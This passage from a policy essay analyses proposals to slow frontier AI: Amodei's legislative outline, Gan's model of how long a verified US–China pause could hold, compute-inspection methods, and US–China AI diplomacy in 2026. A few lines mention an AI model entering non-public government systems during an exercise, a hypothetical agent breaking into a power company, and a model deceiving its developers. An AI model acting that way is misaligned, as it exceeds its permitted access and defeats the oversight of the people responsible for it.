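In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where they could verify compliance. The heads of other leading companies quickly backed a slower pace. On November 30 he followed this with an outline of legislation for companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh summarizes it, the law would require:

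- risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally
- tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block both training and release
- evaluators with access like that of employees
- a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help improve the next one
- limits on training or deploying models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities.

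Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. He rejected a general pause as both infeasible and undesirable.

This comes much closer to passing the test than the July letter does. The waiting period would start with a new model rather than a vague sense that progress is too fast, although someone would still have to define "significantly more capable". The outline is strongest on who decides. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that Amodei suggested Congress could empower a federal center for AI standards to determine when a pause was warranted. The outline also specifies the length of the wait, but Congress has no deadline for passing the law.

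Anthropic has begun some of the preparation. It has let in outside evaluators, delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that 14 days is far shorter than the wait Amodei recommends that the law require. Parekh adds that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

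The proposed law would bind American developers whatever Chinese ones did, so Amodei has to argue that America's lead is large enough to allow it. If a company produced two much stronger models a year and waited 90 days after each, the waits would, in the worst case, add up to about six months a year, as much as the lower estimate of that lead. The true delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using older models and could spend the time on safety. Amodei also wants tighter limits on exports to China, which might protect the lead but would make Beijing less willing to cooperate.

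A chief executive's essay does not oblige elected officials to act. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after the September proposal. A candidate could turn the proposal into a testable promise by naming a date for sending Congress a bill and saying how long the wait would last.

### Whether the rules serve the companies

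David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses making small custom models cannot. Karpf (2026) wanted the industry regulated, but he also objected to the plan that September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

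Anthropic's sacrifices don't settle the matter, because its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delays. That doesn't show why investors were buying, but if slowing down made the company more valuable, it's not clear that the delays were a sacrifice.

The details of the outline count against the charge of capture. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most of the small firms Sacks mentioned would be exempt. They would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking only its own advantage would more likely ask for weak federal rules that overrode state laws and shielded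 it from liability.

Sacks also told the companies in September that they did not need anyone's permission to slow down, according to Saunders. That would be a fair challenge if slowing were best for each company whatever its rivals did. But in the middle case, a company can sincerely want everyone to slow and still refuse to go first. Such a company might ask for a law without slowing down itself, but so might one that expects the law never to pass.

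Even a sincere slowdown would help whoever was ahead when it began, because rivals would have less chance to catch up. A startup has reason to worry about that, and so does China, especially if an American president offered a joint slowdown while keeping limits on chip exports. Chinese officials could fully agree about the danger and still want an assurance about America's lead, or a share of the benefits, before they slowed down.

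## How inspection and time to respond hold an agreement together

If Chinese officials could check what American developers were building, they could join a slowdown without trusting the president who proposed it. Verification (the methods each party uses to check on the other) makes a promise believable if it would expose cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, a country got 5 by racing while its rival slowed, 3 if both slowed and 1 if both raced. Suppose a cheater gets only 1 if its rival finds out in time to race too. If the chance of that is 50%, cheating is worth 3 on average, the same as keeping the agreement. Inspection can therefore work without catching every violation, as long as it catches enough of them before the cheater has won. Gan notes in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that a 1989 US government assessment of the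 START nuclear arms talks listed collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered and having countermeasures ready as separate tasks.

### Why rivals rarely accept inspection

Rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so could save them a great deal of money and each could prove its compliance by allowing inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to endanger the inspected country.

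In their model, one state may secretly build weapons, and the other may respond by attacking or by arming too. Let L be the lowest chance of detection that would deter the first state from cheating. Let H be the highest chance of detection that inspections can provide before the second state learns so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if

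L ≤ H.

If deterring cheating takes a 60% chance of detection, but anything above 40% would expose the country's defenses, no level of inspection will work. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating is higher when a state could quickly build something decisive. The chance a state can accept is lower when the weapons are kept near other secrets, or when they resemble civilian goods, because inspectors then have to look more closely to reach the same chance of detection. If inspections exposed nothing except cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could go everywhere.

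Coe and Vaynman use Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that guarded him. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

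The same mistake is possible with AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agreement could presume a country is cheating if it refuses to cooperate with inspectors. That would discourage refusal, but a government might also refuse because the building held unrelated military secrets.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so spies could count them. Checking armies and aircraft factories would have required inspectors, and the British Admiralty feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

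In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators found a way to verify the elimination of land-based intermediate-range missiles while limiting what inspectors could learn about other weapons. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept them in its own factories. The two sides settled for less access, and the United States devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

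Frontier AI training requires large buildings that private companies own, which makes inspection easier. But armies and spy agencies can use the same chips, and a model's weights are secrets that a thief could copy. An AI agreement would therefore need something like the missile sensor, which shows inspectors one fact and reveals little else.

### A leader, a follower and a shrinking window

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two countries would have reason to keep an agreement to pause frontier AI. One country leads, and the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. If the leader stops while the follower continues, the follower slows down because it has less to learn from the leader as it catches up.

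In the simplest version of Gan's model, the follower's own research moves at a constant speed a, diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, and the gap is G when the leader stops. The follower catches up after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. If the leader is six months ahead and diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress at first, catching up takes about 12 months. A follower that relied entirely on its own research at constant speed would need only six.

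During a pause, both countries stop improving their models, so the gap stays the same. But they keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the example. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. A secret program that started a year into the pause could therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that started on the first day. The follower's catch-up time is 12 months on the first day of the pause, but only 8.61 months a year later and 5.74 months a year after that.

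The leader's response window is the time it has to respond to a secret advance by the follower before the follower catches up. It equals the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own work. Two governments could look at an unchanged gap between their best models and miss that the window had halved.

### How much monitoring deters cheating

Gan gives each country four payoffs. In the example they are the same for both:

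- C, when both pause, is 2.5.
- T, when a country advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time, is 3.2.
- R, when both race, is 1.0.
- S, when a country stays paused while its rival advances, is 0.6.

These numbers are calculated from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. For example, C is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, and T is 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8.

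Suppose monitoring would uncover a secret program at an average rate of m findings per month, and the response window is w months. The chance of catching a cheater in time is then 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ. A cheater who is caught ends up in a race and gets R, and one who isn't gets T. A country therefore complies if

C ≥ (1 − e⁻ᵐʷ)R + e⁻ᵐʷT.

Rearranging this gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

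Here ξ measures the temptation to cheat, and it equals ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff from cooperation by η for every unit of m. A country joins only if cooperation is still better than racing after this reduction, so m can be at most (C − R)/η. If η is 27, the limit is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings per month.

Proposition 4 in Gan's paper combines the two requirements. If T > C > R > S for both countries, which Gan labels A and B, they can sustain an agreement if and only if

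max(ξ_A/w_A, ξ_B/w_B) ≤ min[(C_A − R_A)/η_A, (C_B − R_B)/η_B].

Monitoring must be strong enough to deter the more tempted country without harming either country more than cooperation benefits it. Each country's window is the time its rival has to respond if it cheats. Gan fixes the time to respond to a breakout by the leader at 12 months, so in this example the follower's shrinking catch-up time determines how long the agreement lasts.

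| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff from cooperating after paying for it | Better than racing (1.00)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The two limits meet when the window is 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556). Catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than accept the amount of inspection needed to do so.

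If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and the agreement would remain supportable through month 31.8. By then, a cheater would need more time than remains in the example's 36-month pause, so this version of the game no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.79 months, but they have only 12 even on the first day, so they would never agree. A slow response would also shorten the agreement, which would be supportable only through month 10.9 if the leader took two months to restart.

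Deterring cheating in this model is much easier than preventing it. On the first day, monitoring that deters the follower would catch a secret program in time in only 32% of cases. To limit a cheater's chance of success to 10%, a government would need about six times as much monitoring, which would cost 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. Many leaders would probably not stake their country's security on a system that misses two cheaters in three, even if they calculated that a rational rival wouldn't cheat.

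The leader must also be willing to restart after discovering a violation. In the example it is, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and continuing to wait is worth 0.6. But many of Gan's other numbers come from a scenario in which a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level of danger the leader would rather keep waiting, and the follower knows it. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and by month 10.4 the agreement is no longer supportable. Fear of AI can therefore make a country want a slowdown while weakening its ability to deter cheating.

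### How much the dates depend on assumptions

Gan chose the values for survival, control, catastrophe and monitoring to illustrate the model, and says no evidence guides those for survival and control. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are judgments by a group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project. The growth in computing power and its effect on research are also assumptions.

The end date depends heavily on these inputs. If computing power doubled every three months, the agreement would be supportable only through month 10.9. If the time to respond to a breakout by the leader also shrank as computing power grew, the end date could be month 12.4. The agreement would last until month 25.5 if both countries also did the same safety research and verified it, because that would make cooperation safer and more valuable.

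Closely matched rivals have the most difficulty reaching and keeping an agreement. A follower six months behind the leader, but with equal computing power, would catch up in 4.4 months through its own research. At the example's monitoring cost, the two could not start an agreement. If their models were equally capable, a secret advance would immediately put the cheater ahead. They could sustain an agreement only if a cheater needed a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage.

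A more basic assumption is that being overtaken during the pause is itself a disaster. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would lose its lead but still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In that case, cheating matters only if a country can do something decisive with a temporary lead. The finding that the window shrinks as unused computing power piles up is therefore more dependable than the figure of month 18.9, which is not a forecast.

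Gan also disagrees with Coe and Vaynman about the drawbacks of inspection. Gan counts only the resources it takes. Coe and Vaynman argue that the budget for inspectors is usually negligible compared with the cost of arming, and that the main drawback is the sensitive information that inspection exposes. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the initial hardware for monitoring AI would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. If so, governments would probably reach the limit of what they could safely reveal before the limit of what they could afford. Time to respond would still matter, because governments with less of it would need more monitoring, which would reveal more.

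### What the clock means for Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a detailed proposal called Plan A, which Kokotajlo helped write. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. They halt frontier development in 2035, once AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040.

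Under Gan's baseline assumptions, an agreement for a five-year pause would stop being supportable less than a third of the way through. Halving the cost of monitoring would not be enough to sustain it for the full five years. Catch-up time falls from 5.45 months at month 25.4 to 4.45 months at month 30.6, and if that trend continued, it would fall below 3.45 months after about three years. Plan A would need much cheaper monitoring, larger gains from cooperation, or some way to stop a cheater from using the growing stock of chips.

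The plan described in Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) relies mainly on stopping the cheater. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centers that both could audit. Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The follower in Gan's account, by contrast, can use its normal research program in secret.

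In a rough calculation with the simple version of Gan's model, a follower with 1.5% of its usual computing power would do its own research at about 12% of its usual speed. If it kept learning from the leader at the same rate, it would need about 26 months to catch up instead of 12. If inspectors controlled all new chips, its hidden stock of chips would not grow, so the time available to respond to a secret program would shrink much more slowly. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. According to Alexander, it calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

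However, a government could still expel the inspectors and use all the audited chips to develop stronger AI. Its rival would know at once, but by then each side might have several times as much computing power as when the pause began. *Additional research for Plan A* credits this objection to Tom Davidson, who calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder". It suggests a version of the plan that mainly limits computing power instead of algorithms, which would leave fewer accumulated chips and be easier to enforce. Keeping some chips abroad, as in the bond that Patell and Guest proposed, would also slow such a breakout.

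*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause could leave the world worse off than no pause, with more chips available, less political will and a faster, more dangerous takeoff. It adds, however, that even a naive slowdown would probably be better than nothing. A politician's promise to pause should therefore also cover how many chips each country may add during the pause.

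### What inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a country's declared computing follows the rules, and that the country has no large amount of undeclared computing. The second task starts with counting chips and finding data centers.

Chip counts have a good starting point because a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). But sales records don't show where every chip ended up. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power.

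The hidden share of China's chips could be smaller than a third under an agreement, because the Chinese government could declare smuggled chips and many may sit in data centers too large to conceal. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI computing is in large, declarable data centers. But American inspectors would have trouble telling whether a Chinese declaration was complete, because their own estimate of the smuggled total could be off by several hundred thousand chips. If 10% of the follower's computing power stayed hidden instead of 1.5%, the catch-up time in the rough calculation above would fall from 26 months to about 19.

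Large data centers are easier to find than individual chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the leading one in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, and that power needs were doubling every year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one independent check among several. These images can show a building and its cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

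To learn that, inspectors would need records of what the chips computed. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one approach. The data center commits to a record of its work before it knows which parts inspectors will check. The inspectors then pick entries at random and repeat those computations to see whether the results match. If 1% of the entries were false, checking 300 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

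Repeating the work could expose the model and its data, so both countries would need to trust the computers used to repeat it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a jointly verified data center that could run these checks without revealing the model or its data, much as the sensor protected secrets when checking missiles.

Other methods need less new technology. Governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, interview staff and use their intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues consider these the most readily available options, but it is unclear how well these methods would work because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and argues that the United States and China could place inspectors inside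 AI companies now, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs.

Resident inspectors would remove the technical excuse for delay. They would also see trade secrets, security weaknesses and perhaps military work, and governments have refused inspection in the past to avoid that kind of exposure. An agreement could start with resident inspectors only if both governments feared the AI race more than each other's spying.

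| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centers are | Available now | Cannot show what the chips are doing |
| Chip counts and sales records | How much computing power each country has | Could start now, with gaps | Smuggled and hidden chips |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secret projects and false declarations | Mostly available now | A small, loyal group may escape notice |
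| Resident inspectors | What researchers are working on | Could start now if governments agreed | Exposes many other secrets |
| Network taps and power sensors on existing chips | Whether chips are doing the declared work | Needs development | A determined state may be able to fool them |
| Repeating samples of recorded work | Whether training records are true | Needs development and trusted computers | Could leak models and data |
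| Security features built into chips | A detailed log of each chip's work | Needs development and perhaps new chips | Neither country may trust the other's chip makers |

Estimates of how long the monitoring technology would take to develop vary. Alexander says the technology for Plan A could be ready in one to two years, but he has recommended grants to organizations building it and may be optimistic. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that countries could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They thought detailed rules on AI weapons would remain hard to verify even then. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but expected that states could evade the hardware methods until researchers made substantial progress.

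The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government speed up this work. A candidate who promises a verified agreement could commit to funding the work and to opening an American data center for trials, neither of which needs China's consent.

### When better algorithms outgrow the limits

Inspectors can find a training run because it needs so many chips, but Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that this could change. If training a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips when an agreement begins, and better algorithms cut that number to a third each year, it would take about 400 chips after five years. Inspectors could miss a training run that small, because Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

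Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but inspectors would then have to enter smaller and more ordinary data centers, including ones with no connection to frontier AI. Harack and colleagues plan for this, assuming that algorithms will improve quickly and that developers will be able to train one model across many small sites. Their proposals may therefore remain effective as algorithms improve, but they would require much wider inspection.

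Another option is to slow the improvement itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement from MIRI, would restrict some AI research as well as large training runs. It acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. Research is much harder to inspect than a data center, because a few people can develop an idea on ordinary computers, and inspectors would have to read their messages and question them about their work.

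Plan A also tries to slow improvements in algorithms, but Alexander accepts that inspection would eventually fail. Once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, anyone might be hiding enough hardware to do it. This is partly why the plan aims to finish its safety work within a decade or two.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a related problem. If both governments learned of a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on a few hidden machines, either could use it without the other knowing. The agreement would then hold only if each government feared losing control enough to refuse to build superintelligence even if its rival might.

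## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

Since 2024, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep people involved in military decisions. They announced most of this in separate statements, and the wording does not always match. They have not agreed to limit any chips, data centers or training runs, so inspectors would currently have nothing to check.

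### From Geneva to Beijing

President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They issued no joint statement. The White House described a "candid and constructive" discussion of safety and said American officials had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. In its own account, China criticized American restrictions on Chinese AI and called for the United Nations to lead on global rules. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

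When Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States had adopted the policy in 2022, and its officials had publicly urged China to do the same, so the statement was a small diplomatic success for the United States. But there was little sign that China had ever wanted to let AI launch nuclear weapons, so China may have given up nothing by agreeing.

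Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, bargained over soybeans and tariffs, and made a trade deal. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) listed Chinese commitments on rare earth elements, fentanyl ingredients and American semiconductor companies, but none on AI. Two days after the meeting, Xi sought AI rules with other countries, promoting a Chinese proposal for a world AI organization at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

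Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, and met Xi Jinping. Neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (*What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*). Four days after Trump left, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said, in answer to a question, that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

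China may have agreed for reasons that had little to do with AI safety. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce and avoid new tariffs and export controls. Chinese commentators suspected that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026).

### The Washington summit

The talks began in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington. China's Commerce Ministry announced that officials had held their first AI dialogue as part of the two countries' regular trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). It was the first under Trump, but officials had also met in Geneva two years before.

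Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks. Putting trade officials in charge gives the talks regular meetings and senior attention, but an argument over tariffs could interrupt them.

At the end of Xi's visit, each government published its own summary. Both summaries, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. They differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House said would occur "by November 2026" and China said would occur "in November 2026".

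The two governments also used different names for the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's summary called it AI throughout. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". The difference could matter in an emergency, because an American official who wanted to keep quiet about an accident could argue that an ordinary model was not superintelligent and so was not covered.

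Neither summary explained what would count as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents to report or how either side should respond to an alert. The article also mentions that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an exercise in June. If a model entered a Chinese ministry's systems in the same way, nobody outside the two governments could tell whether Washington was supposed to report it.

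Chinese officials seem to have wanted more detail. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview of the November talks posted by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the channel could not remain a verbal agreement. It called for the two countries to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one. If Chinese negotiators really proposed a penalty, they were asking for something both governments had left out of their commitments.

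Bessent described a different agenda in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither subject. The Chinese government has said more about international rules. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, told American visitors in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

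### The November round and the Shenzhen understanding

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. Trump and Xi attended the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19, and Bessent had said that their meeting there would advance the dialogue. But on November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the two countries should discuss next, still had a caption listing the next round for November. As of early December, neither government appears to have published an account of a separate meeting of officials. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the leaders' meeting as the round.

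If no round took place, the two governments missed the only deadline they had set each other on AI, and neither faced consequences for it.

In Shenzhen, Trump publicly opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump's position also hurts the prospects of Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, which would need American support.

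Bessent announced the main AI result in a television interview with CNBC after returning from China. He said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

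One of these rules covers every military decision, including a drone's choice of target, and the other covers only major operations. Both are broader than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than that statement's "control". A soldier who approves a hundred targets an hour from an AI-generated list is involved in each decision but may not control it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

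An incident from the spring shows why the wording matters. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary that cites CNN, says an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship during the war with Iran. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Aircraft had already taken off to support a boarding operation when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is right, the operation nearly went ahead even though humans were involved throughout.

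### Four questions for each agreement

The table applies four tests to each AI agreement, and to the 2025 trade deal for comparison.

| Agreement | Is there a dated obligation? | Could the other side see a breach? | Would a breach cost anything? | Does either side give up something it wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | No | There was nothing to breach | No | No |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | No | Almost certainly not | Some reputation, if anyone found out | Probably not |
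| **Trade deal, 2025** | Yes, most terms ran to November 10, 2026 | Yes, mostly | Yes, the other side could bring back tariffs or export controls | Yes |
| Promise of AI talks, May 2026 | No | Yes, if no talks followed | Little | No |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Yes, a meeting due in November | Partly, since officials can meet in private | Little | No |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | No | Only if it detected the incident itself | Little | Some secrecy |
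| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | No | Rarely | Nothing announced | Possibly, if applied strictly |

The trade deal passes all four tests, and no AI agreement comes close to doing so. For example, the United States delayed an export rule on affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies until November 10, 2026 (Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*), while China suspended its controls on rare earths until the same month. Each could retaliate within days if the other broke the deal. Both governments know how to make enforceable commitments, so they probably chose to keep their AI agreements vague.

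The incident channel could work for some incidents without any penalty, although it looks weak in the table. Suppose a government loses 2 in embarrassment and secrets by reporting an incident, but loses 50 if it stays silent and the other side notices the incident and mistakes it for an attack. Reporting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of such a mistake is above 2/50, or 4%.

An American AI agent that broke into a Chinese power company would easily meet that threshold, and Washington would want to call Beijing before Beijing drew its own conclusions. A model that deceived its developers inside a closed laboratory would not meet it, because China would never notice. The channel could therefore help prevent an accidental war, but it would do much less to help either government learn how dangerous the other's most advanced models were, which they would need to know before agreeing to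 slow down.

### Chips as a signal

Exports of AI chips are the best test of American intentions, because selling chips to China gives up some of the American lead.

The United States has sent mixed signals on chip exports to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, then reversed the decision in July. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking 25% of the revenue. One contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford University's DigiChina forum, counted this easing as part of a mutual de-escalation that began in late 2025, but noted that strict controls on the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines remained.

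The sale of H200s to China is a stronger reassurance than anything in the AI dialogue. A government determined to hold China back would be reluctant to sell it these chips, and delivered chips are harder to take back than a promise.

But the administration had other reasons to sell. The sales brought in revenue, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed its sale, which suggests that they saw dependence on American chips as a risk. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American curbs would only push China toward self-sufficiency. Today's sales will do little to reassure Beijing if it expects the next president to cut off supplies.

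Chip sales may persuade China that America is not trying to contain it, but they can also work against a slowdown by giving China more computing power to hide, or to use if an agreement collapses. Tighter controls would have the opposite effects. A president who wanted a slowdown would probably do better to offer chips as part of an agreement, with inspectors tracking where they went, than to sell them before negotiating.

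American officials have kept chip controls separate from talks on AI. According to Huxiu, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were not on the agenda for the September talks. Leaving them out made the talks easier to hold, but it also removed the concession China would most likely have wanted in return for limits on its own AI.

In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that Nvidia had an interim chief executive and that the investor Kevin O'Leary thought Jensen Huang was unlikely to return to the job. Huang had been one of the most prominent American advocates of selling chips to China, so Beijing might reasonably worry that sales would become harder to predict. But a change of chief executive at a private company does not commit the American government to anything, and the next decision on export licenses will be better evidence of its policy.

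### What else each side can observe

American pressure on Chinese companies continued through the talks. Huxiu reports that on September 8, less than two weeks before the AI dialogue, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training a model on a rival model's outputs to copy its abilities. China objected but still attended the dialogue. Udinmwen, reporting on the Shenzhen understanding, also mentions that Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies.

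A suspicious official in Beijing would see this as a policy of containment with a crisis hotline added. A less suspicious official might note that both governments kept talking despite the accusations, as rivals would if they had a real interest in avoiding accidents. The two governments' conduct fits either view, so it should not change many minds.

Trump's statements are more informative because he concedes so little in them. After agreeing to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. If he had planned to trick China into slowing down, he would have promised a slowdown of his own. Chinese officials can therefore believe that he means the little he has agreed to, since avoiding an accidental war serves him too. They can also conclude that he will not offer to limit frontier AI unless something changes his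 mind.

China's calls for human control are harder to interpret. A country that is behind in a race has a reason to favor rules that slow the leader, whether or not it fears the technology. Guo said in September that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). China has many supporters there and can veto any binding Security Council resolution, so American officials could see the proposal as a bid for influence.

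China's domestic rules are better evidence than its speeches, but they mostly show that the government can control AI companies, not that it wants to slow them down. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow strict content rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In September 2025 China also began requiring labels on AI-generated content. Beijing can make its AI companies do things they would rather not do, so it could probably enforce a slowdown if it wanted one.

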